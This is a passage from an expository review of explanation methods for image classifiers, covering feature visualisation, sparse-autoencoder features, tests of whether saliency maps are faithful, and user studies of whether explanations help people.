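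Selecting photographs also introduces bias. Zhou and colleagues point out that keeping every image above a threshold yields mostly images just above it when high activations are rare, and that a slightly different threshold can change the set considerably. Keeping only the top few images avoids the threshold but may return several versions of one extreme case. Both methods can select only from the collection, which may not contain the unit's strongest stimulus.

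Photographs show which natural inputs usually excite the unit, while optimisation shows what could excite it most, whether or not such an image ever occurs. Fel and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to supplement other methods, and some of their figures show each one beside patches of real photographs that excite the same feature. They also cite experiments in which people learned more from photographs alone.

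### Vision transformers and sparse-autoencoder features

Activation maximisation needs only gradients, so the same search works on vision transformers, but the user has to decide what counts as a unit. Each token is a list of numbers, and Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in that list, combined across all tokens, as the counterpart of a convolutional channel. They applied the same Fourier-based procedure with random transformations to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16, using 1,000 steps per unit.

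All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the transformer's use of attention instead of local filters. They do not test this explanation, and the search could also work less well on transformers. Their results seem to conflict with Fel and colleagues' report that the Fourier method fails on such networks. The two groups probably judged the images by different standards, since a picture can have recognisable spots or wings and still be full of noise.

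MACO narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Other classifiers recognised 82–97% of the images it generated for the convolutional ResNetV2, 64–96% of those for FlexiViT and 48–84% of those for the standard vision transformer.

Single neurons are often poor targets in either type of network, because one neuron may help represent several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of features, with a penalty that keeps most features near zero for any one image. Activation maximisation can then follow the same procedure but maximise $v^{\top} a(x)$ instead of a single neuron's activation, where $a(x)$ is the layer's list of activations and $v$ is the direction the autoencoder assigns to a feature.

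In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained such an autoencoder on the last pooling layer of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to recognise ten ImageNet classes. For the feature most strongly associated with "golf ball", the search began with random noise, then produced vague circles and finally objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This is a favourable case because the layer lies just before the class scores and the feature belongs almost entirely to one class. The result is therefore close to an ordinary class image.

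The features that Zhou and colleagues chose in DINOv3 are harder to picture, because they come from the middle of a much larger network and don't correspond to named classes. One seemed to respond to heart shapes and another to wings, although Zhou and colleagues stress that these labels are their own interpretation of the pictures. MACO excited such features about as strongly as EnergyDPS did, but its images often contained fine noise. So for features inside large networks, the main difficulty is finding a suitable prior rather than reaching a high activation. The prior must be strong enough to make the picture readable but weak enough that the feature determines what it shows.

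## Do the explanations match what the classifier computes?

A clear map or feature visualisation can still misrepresent the classifier it came from. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier computes. Researchers can rarely measure it directly, because they would already need to know which parts of the image the classifier relied on. Instead, they test for an expected consequence of faithfulness, such as a fall in the class score when they remove the marked region. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

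### The pointing game

Some tests compare a saliency map with objects that people have labelled in the photograph. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside an object of the class it explains, and the accuracy is the fraction of maps that score a hit. Fong and colleagues ran this test on 4,952 test photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and about 50,000 photographs from COCO, with a separate map for each class in a photograph.

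| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the centre | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| gradient map | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.9% | 77.2% | 39.1% | 42.1% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

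Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative values to zero at certain layers as it passes the gradient back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Extremal perturbations did best on VOC with VGG16, scoring 88.0%, but Grad-CAM beat them in the other three comparisons. The 88.0% is also less impressive because always pointing at the centre, where photographers tend to place objects, scores 69.6%. On a harder subset of the VOC photographs, extremal perturbations scored 76.1% and pointing at the centre scored 42.4%.

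An extremal mask is almost binary, so it has no single highest point. Fong and colleagues therefore added up masks of four different areas, blurred the sum and pointed at its peak. The pointing game tested this combined map, which users of the method would not normally look at.

A map can mark the object even if the classifier did not use it. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would mark the water and be scored as a miss, while a program that finds boats without using the classifier would be scored as a hit.

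### Insertion and deletion curves

Removal tests run the classifier on altered images. Telnoff and colleagues reported deletion and insertion scores for scanned pages. The deletion score is the average class score as parts of the image are removed in the map's order, and the insertion score is the average as the parts are restored in that order. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

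In the two-bird image, where A and B are the birds, these are the averages over the five points of each curve for three possible rankings:

| Ranking of the patches | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.386 | 0.726 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.726 | 0.386 |

The second ranking could come from a map that highlights only one bird. Deletion penalises this map heavily, but insertion hardly does, because one bird is enough for a high score. For the other classifier, which needs both birds, the first two rankings score 0.224 and 0.232 on deletion and 0.564 and 0.232 on insertion, so only insertion separates them. Reporting just one of the two metrics is therefore risky. Both metrics also depend only on the order of importance in a map, so a map that gives bird A nine times the importance of bird B gets the same result as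 one that treats them almost equally.

Mask methods have an advantage on deletion curves because the deletion game optimises almost exactly what the curve measures. A good result confirms that the search worked on this classifier with this replacement for the deleted pixels, but it is weak evidence that the method is better than one that never optimised the score. A fairer test would use a replacement that the search had not used.

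A deletion score can also be low because the altered images are strange, rather than because they have lost evidence. This may be why integrated gradients, which removed scattered pixels, scored better than Brinner and Zarrieß's smooth masks.

### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019 to distinguish whether removing pixels lowers a classifier's accuracy because evidence is lost or because the altered images differ from its training images. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Since the new network was trained on such images, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the class.

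But ROAR tests a new network, not the one being explained. Suppose a classifier recognises ducks only by their beaks, and a faithful map marks the beaks. A new network trained on ducks without beaks can learn to recognise their feet, so its accuracy may barely fall, and ROAR would give the map a poor score. The new network can also learn the label from the shape of the removed region, which is the same encoding problem that affects masking models.

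ROAD (Remove and Debias), a 2022 successor, keeps the original classifier instead of retraining it. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the outline of the removed region is harder to detect. But the result again depends on what replaces the removed pixels. A large removed region becomes a smooth patch, which is still unlike most photographs.

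### Randomising the classifier

If an explanation depends on what the classifier has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One reason for the tests was that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any classifier.

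In the first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from top to bottom, and compared the new map with the original after each step. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random.

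In maps made with integrated gradients or the gradient multiplied by the image, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed value, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

The two-pixel classifier $3x_1 + x_2$ shows how this can happen. For the image $(1, 0)$, the gradient times the image is $(3, 0)$. Replacing the weights with random values, say $-2$ and $5$, changes it to $(-2, 0)$. The sign flips, but the first pixel still has the largest absolute value because the second is black. The absolute values of the gradient alone change from $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 5)$, which reverses the ranking. For a handwritten digit on a black background, the gradient times the image is likewise zero at every background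 pixel, so the digit's shape remains visible whatever the weights are.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new images. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit.

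These results are stronger evidence against the pointing game than the argument about boats, because Guided Backpropagation had beaten the plain gradient map in three of the four columns above. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* also notes that methods that failed the randomisation tests had done well on other measures.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of these checks depends on the task as well as the method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a network with random weights may respond mainly to the digit. If the trained network also relies on the digit, the two networks' maps should look alike even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs may have a milder version of this problem, since many show one centred object.

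They propose averaging the difference between the maps over the tasks in which an image $x$ could appear:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a network with random weights. With only the ordinary task, this is Adebayo and colleagues' test. Yona and Greenfeld added a second task, in which they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

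This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which the 2018 results had seemed to rule out. But someone who uses it to debug an ordinary ImageNet classifier still gets a map that would hardly change if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method whose output doesn't depend on the model. They also worry that the revised test is too weak, since both of the methods they tried pass it.

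Another re-examination, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), agrees more closely with the original. Of the eight methods it tested, all those that leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

Passing the weight randomisation test is only weak evidence that an explanation matches what the classifier computes. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass easily, because new weights would give a new pattern. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between explanations before and after randomisation and presents this as a sign that the salient regions are "what the model sees", which is a stronger conclusion than the test can support.

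Adebayo and colleagues concentrated on gradient-based methods. Fong and colleagues later applied the weight test to a version of extremal perturbations that combines preservation and deletion. The masks changed markedly as they randomised VGG16 from the top layer down, though they showed this with example images and did not measure the similarity. This is unsurprising, because mask searches and LIME both work from the classifier's outputs, so new weights are likely to change their explanations. The test would be more revealing for a masking model. If one still outlined objects neatly after training against a randomised classifier, the outlines would be coming from its own pre-trained layers.

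### Images with a known answer

A more direct approach is to design a task in which only one part of the image can explain the label. In another of Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. On the same images, the gradient map and Guided Backpropagation each marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

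They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a second group that included baboons. The label was always the class from the first group and their positions were random, so a network had to identify the espresso and could learn nothing useful from the baboon. After training, the maps in their examples marked only the espresso, while maps from networks without this training marked both photographs.

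The known answer about what the network uses is still inferred from the data. The network for the paired photographs classified about 77% of them correctly, so it may have responded to the wrong half of some images. A map that marked the baboon in those images could be faithful to the network.

Planting a cue raises the same difficulty. If an experimenter puts a small coloured square on every training photograph of one class, faithful maps should mark the square only if the classifier relies on it. The experimenter would first have to check this, for example by adding the square to other photographs and seeing whether the label changes. The identification codes on scanned documents were an accidental cue of this kind, and LIME often missed them when its superpixels did not fit the codes.

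FunnyBirds, a dataset that Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, which avoids most of the problem of choosing what to put in the beak's place. The change in the class score when a part is removed gives a reference value for that part's importance. But the birds are much simpler than photographs, and an explanation method that does well on them may do worse where objects overlap and evidence is spread across the background.

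### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Tests on examples can't rule out failures elsewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit for methods that give each feature a number $\Phi_j$ and have two properties. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which plays the part of the replacement:

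$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $x$ is the image and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, it gives each feature the number that feature would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed, for example whether the output rises, falls or stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it, which reasonably large neural networks can do.

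Suppose the user then applies any rule that decides between two behaviours from the numbers alone. Its specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

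The proof works by building counterexamples, and a model that adds up separate functions of each feature is enough to see the idea. Completeness and linearity together then force

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The attribution depends on the function's value at the image and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope at the image. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the baseline is black. Two classifiers both score 0.2 when the pixel is black and 0.6 at its actual brightness, but at that point one score is rising with brightness and the other is falling. Any method with both properties gives the pixel 0.4 for each classifier, whereas the gradient would distinguish them.

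A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and tried to predict the effect from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), integrated gradients, gradients and LIME were all close to guessing, although the last two, which are simpler, sometimes did much better on tabular data. These results are weaker evidence about photographs than the theorem might suggest, because few people consult a saliency map to learn the effect of slightly brightening one pixel, and the LIME in these experiments added noise to pixels instead of removing superpixels.

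The theorem covers exact Shapley values for features such as pixel brightness. KernelSHAP on superpixels gives each feature only two settings, kept or removed, a case the proof does not directly address. But KernelSHAP fails in a similar way on the two-bird image. Its values are the same whether the classifier needs only one bird or both, although removing bird A alone lowers the classifier's output by 0.02 in the first case and 0.83 in the second.

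The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete, as the shrinking total in the shape-detector example shows. It also doesn't cover learned masks, which don't divide the score among features, or activation maximisation, which doesn't explain an individual image. Mask methods may still be unreliable, since Bilodeau and colleagues say that nobody has yet established mathematically when they can be trusted.

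Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change no faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, the feature can move by $\delta$, and a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output counts as important. With $n$ random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an important feature with a probability of at least

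$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a probability of about 92%. Testing ten pixels at once, such as part of a watermark, takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so direct querying suits narrow questions better than a search of a whole photograph.

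### Similar predictions, different maps

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared explanations of different networks trained for the same purpose. The networks output a rating instead of class scores, predicting how authentic people had judged AI-generated images to be. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six pre-trained networks, left their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each ten times. Predictions from two of the six, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated about equally well with the human ratings (0.62 and 0.63).

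The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion that slides squares of three sizes across the image. For any one pre-trained network, the maps mostly stayed similar when the training was repeated, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Part of this stability comes from the fixed layers, which were the same every time.

Maps of different networks agreed much less. Grad-CAM maps were moderately similar at best, and LIME maps had low correlations overall. For occlusion, the average correlation was close to zero for every pair of networks except the two VGGs, where it was 0.35.

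Two networks can reach similar ratings from different parts of an image, so their maps can disagree and still be faithful. The VGG networks, for instance, seem to have learned to predict image quality. Their predictions had almost no correlation with the authenticity ratings once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for the quality ratings. The study's main conclusion is that a map of one accurate network is weak evidence about what people look at.

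A comparison within a single model bears more directly on faithfulness. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 networks and explained the combined model with both LIME and occlusion. LIME's linear model reproduced roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the combined model's outputs, but the LIME and occlusion maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6. The difference can't come from the model, but the methods remove different pieces of the image and summarise the effects differently, so we would expect them to disagree somewhat even if both worked perfectly.

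### Do feature visualisations follow the same path as photographs?

Deletion curves can't test a feature visualisation, because it doesn't rank the parts of a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, propose a different check. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

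They made visualisations for the class units of Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, using Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation $s$ between the activations for pairs of images, and put it on a common scale:

$$\frac{s_{\text{visualisation, photo}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}{s_{\text{same class}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}$$

A value of 1 means that a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another. A value of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of another class are. The values were close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a photograph of a cat was therefore as similar to a photograph of a pizza as it was to the network's visualisation of a cat.

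Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have unusual colours or textures, but they argue that the network should process it like a photograph in the layers that respond to parts of objects. One could reply that activation maximisation looks for an extreme stimulus, which the network need not process in the usual way. The visualisation may then accurately show something that activates the unit but still be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs. Methods with stronger priors, such as MACO, might do better on this check.

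Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the approach has theoretical limits. They consider a user who must predict a unit's activation $f(x)$ on a new image $x$, given only the images that a perfect search finds to have the highest and lowest activation, along with those two activations. Always guessing the midpoint limits the error to half of the range. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even reliably tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

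This remains true even if the user knows that the network came from ordinary training, or that the function is monotonic or convex. It holds even for linear functions of two pixels. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, both $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ reach their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$. But for the image $(1, 0)$, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

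For linear functions, the result depends on how the search limits the image. If it fixes the image's norm instead of each pixel's range, the best image is proportional to the weights and so differs between these two functions. But even with a fixed norm, two non-linear units can share the same best image and respond quite differently to other images. Photographs with high, medium and low activations therefore provide information that one optimal image can't.

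Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods. People can deliberately build models that give misleading explanations, so an auditor shouldn't rely on feature visualisations alone.

### Checking descriptions of units

People often use a feature visualisation or a set of photographs to describe a unit in words, such as "responds to pets". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied the scores researchers use to judge such descriptions. In their example, a unit responds to images of two dogs and a cat, but not to images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

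| Description | Share of activating images that fit | Share of fitting images that activate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is again the Jaccard index, here between the images that fit the description and those that activate the unit. "Pet" ties with "animal" in the first column and with "dog" in the second, so only the overlap identifies it as the right description.

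Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores. The missing labels test starts with a correct description and randomly drops half of the images that fit it, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random images until twice as many fit, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The researchers tried 18 scores on vision and language models and on idealised units, and required a noticeable fall for more than 90% of the units in every test. The five scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, and two standard measures that combine both columns of the table.

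Researchers often show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether a description fits them. This procedure never detected a description that was too broad, because it includes no images that fit the description but leave the unit inactive. The top photographs for a unit can therefore support "bird" just as well as "gull". A single feature visualisation has the same weakness.

Some of the other scores fail on rare features. Suppose a unit responds to one image in 1,000. A description that fits all of those images and an equal number of others is still correct for 99.9% of all images, but its overlap is only 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect description.

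Oikarinen and colleagues then took units whose correct description is known, such as the class units in a network's last layer, and checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88 and the share of activating images that fit the description averaged 0.67. The correct descriptions of units in the middle of a network aren't known, so it is less certain that the same ranking of scores holds for them.

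## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can match what a classifier computes and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers have therefore run experiments that measure how far people trust a classifier, how well they predict its output, and whether they find a fault in it. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others. For example, a map that neatly covers a bird may increase people's trust in the wrong species name, and someone may predict a classifier's label just by recognising the animal, without knowing what the classifier relied on.

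### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known experiment, by Ribeiro and colleagues, tested whether people trusted a classifier and whether they noticed its fault. The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

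The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again. Three independent judges decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

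| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but the experiment had no control group. The same people answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs for longer. They also all saw the same faulty classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too. Ribeiro and colleagues did find that people could use explanations to pick the better of two classifiers, but they tested this only on text.

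Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, but the kind of fault probably matters more. Snow is easy to see and name, it was present in nearly every photograph of a wolf, and both mistakes pointed to it. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise an obvious shortcut when an explanation marks it, but it doesn't measure how often they would discover one that nobody had planted.

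### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied people who don't know which shortcut to look for. They also planted the shortcuts, but they checked that each classifier really used its cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of ten dog breeds, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. If $j$ is that class and $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$, the classifier's spurious score is

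$$P\big( f(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \big)$$

The score is the probability that adding the cue changes another label to $j$. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue. The table gives the average similarity for one set of hand X-rays, where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added.

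| Method | Tag, classifier relies on it | Tag, classifier ignores it | Blur, classifier relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it fairly strongly when the classifier ignored it. Someone who saw a bright tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier relied on it. In the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). No method reliably revealed the blurred background, which Adebayo and colleagues class as a non-visible cue.

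A user who doesn't know about the tag may never look at an X-ray that has one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps that faulty and normal classifiers gave for X-rays without tags. The similarity score was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. But even a clear difference wouldn't help much if the user had no normal classifier to compare with the faulty one.

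The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images.

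Without the warning, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations may have made people somewhat more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the classifier. With the warning, the median was 2 for TCAV and still 3 for the other two kinds of explanation. However, TCAV can test for a cue only if someone has already thought of it and collected examples.

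None of this work tested LIME, learned masks or activation maximisation. Such methods have also exposed real shortcuts in some cases. iGOS++ marked printed characters on chest X-rays, LIME with text boxes found identification codes on scanned pages, and Fong and Vedaldi's masks pointed to the spoon in photographs labelled "chocolate sauce". Adebayo and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 study by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues as a demonstration that explanations can detect spurious cues.

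The two bodies of evidence are compatible. In each of the three cases above, the researchers knew the method well, and the cue was a visible object in the photographs they examined. Earlier work had already identified the codes on the scanned pages. Published successes also don't show how many shortcuts the same researchers missed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) offers a partial reply. It claims, according to its title, that some methods may work without advance knowledge of the shortcut, and it proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task. But a person can still overlook a shortcut that leaves a detectable trace in an explanation.

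### Can people learn to predict the classifier?

Asking people to predict a classifier's output avoids relying on what they say they trust. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 720 who passed their checks. Each participant studied 15 photographs in three sessions of five, together with the classifier's prediction and, in most groups, a saliency map. After each session, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs without seeing any maps. A map shown during the test could have given away the answer without teaching them anything about the classifier.

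The usefulness of a method after $K$ training photographs is the accuracy of people who studied with its maps, divided by the accuracy of people who studied without maps:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone trained with maps, $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone trained on the same photographs without maps, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's output. The photograph's correct label is not used. Another group was trained with maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier, to check whether any map would help by making people pay more attention.

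The first of three tasks repeated the husky and wolf problem with a newly trained network. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, with significant improvements over no map in bold.

| Map seen during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
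|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| striking regions, classifier not used | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| gradient map | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| integrated gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |

The husky result supports the earlier one, and it comes from an experiment with a proper control group. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while the maps made without the classifier didn't help. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, which Colin and colleagues intended so that familiarity with the animals would not be enough. But the study did not include LIME, learned masks or feature visualisations, so it supports Ribeiro and colleagues' general idea rather than their method.

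No method helped with the foxes. The gradient map was one of the weakest methods on huskies but among the best on leaves, so a method's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another.

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, and found a weak and possibly negative relationship. Faithfulness may still matter, because the deletion score is an uncertain measure of it. They also estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were strongly associated with greater usefulness for the huskies, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

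### Deciding whether a label is right

Many people who receive an explanation want to know whether the classifier is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether a learned mask helps people judge this. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's top label and its confidence, and accepted or rejected the label. Some saw nothing else. Others each also saw one of a Grad-CAM map, a combined extremal perturbation map, a map from a separate network that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

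| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, but people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbations or similar photographs than with the label and confidence alone. These scores come from a deliberately difficult collection in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because a third of the photographs were adversarial. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's score on dogs.

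Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a map did about 6 to 8 points better than the rule. But this range includes the prominent-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object. On ordinary dog photographs, people with maps did worse than the rule, probably because most of them couldn't tell the breeds apart.

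The maps' automatic scores again predicted people's accuracy poorly. Nguyen and colleagues compared accuracy with the maps' scores on the pointing game and two other measures of how well a map locates the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, which means that the score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy. They left gradient maps, integrated gradients and SHAP out of the main experiment because people in a pilot study found them too noisy. They did not test LIME.

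In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) removed the class names so that people could not answer from their own knowledge. They ran 19 small studies, with 950 participants in total, of Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with stored patches of training photographs. The studies did not cover LIME, learned masks or feature visualisations.

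In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, about 81% of the predictions people accept at these rates would be correct, barely more than if they accepted every prediction.

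Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias and say that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The experiment does not establish the second claim, because people who tend to answer "correct" whatever they see would have produced much the same figures, and there was no group without explanations for comparison. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, without class names, it would have had no relevant information.

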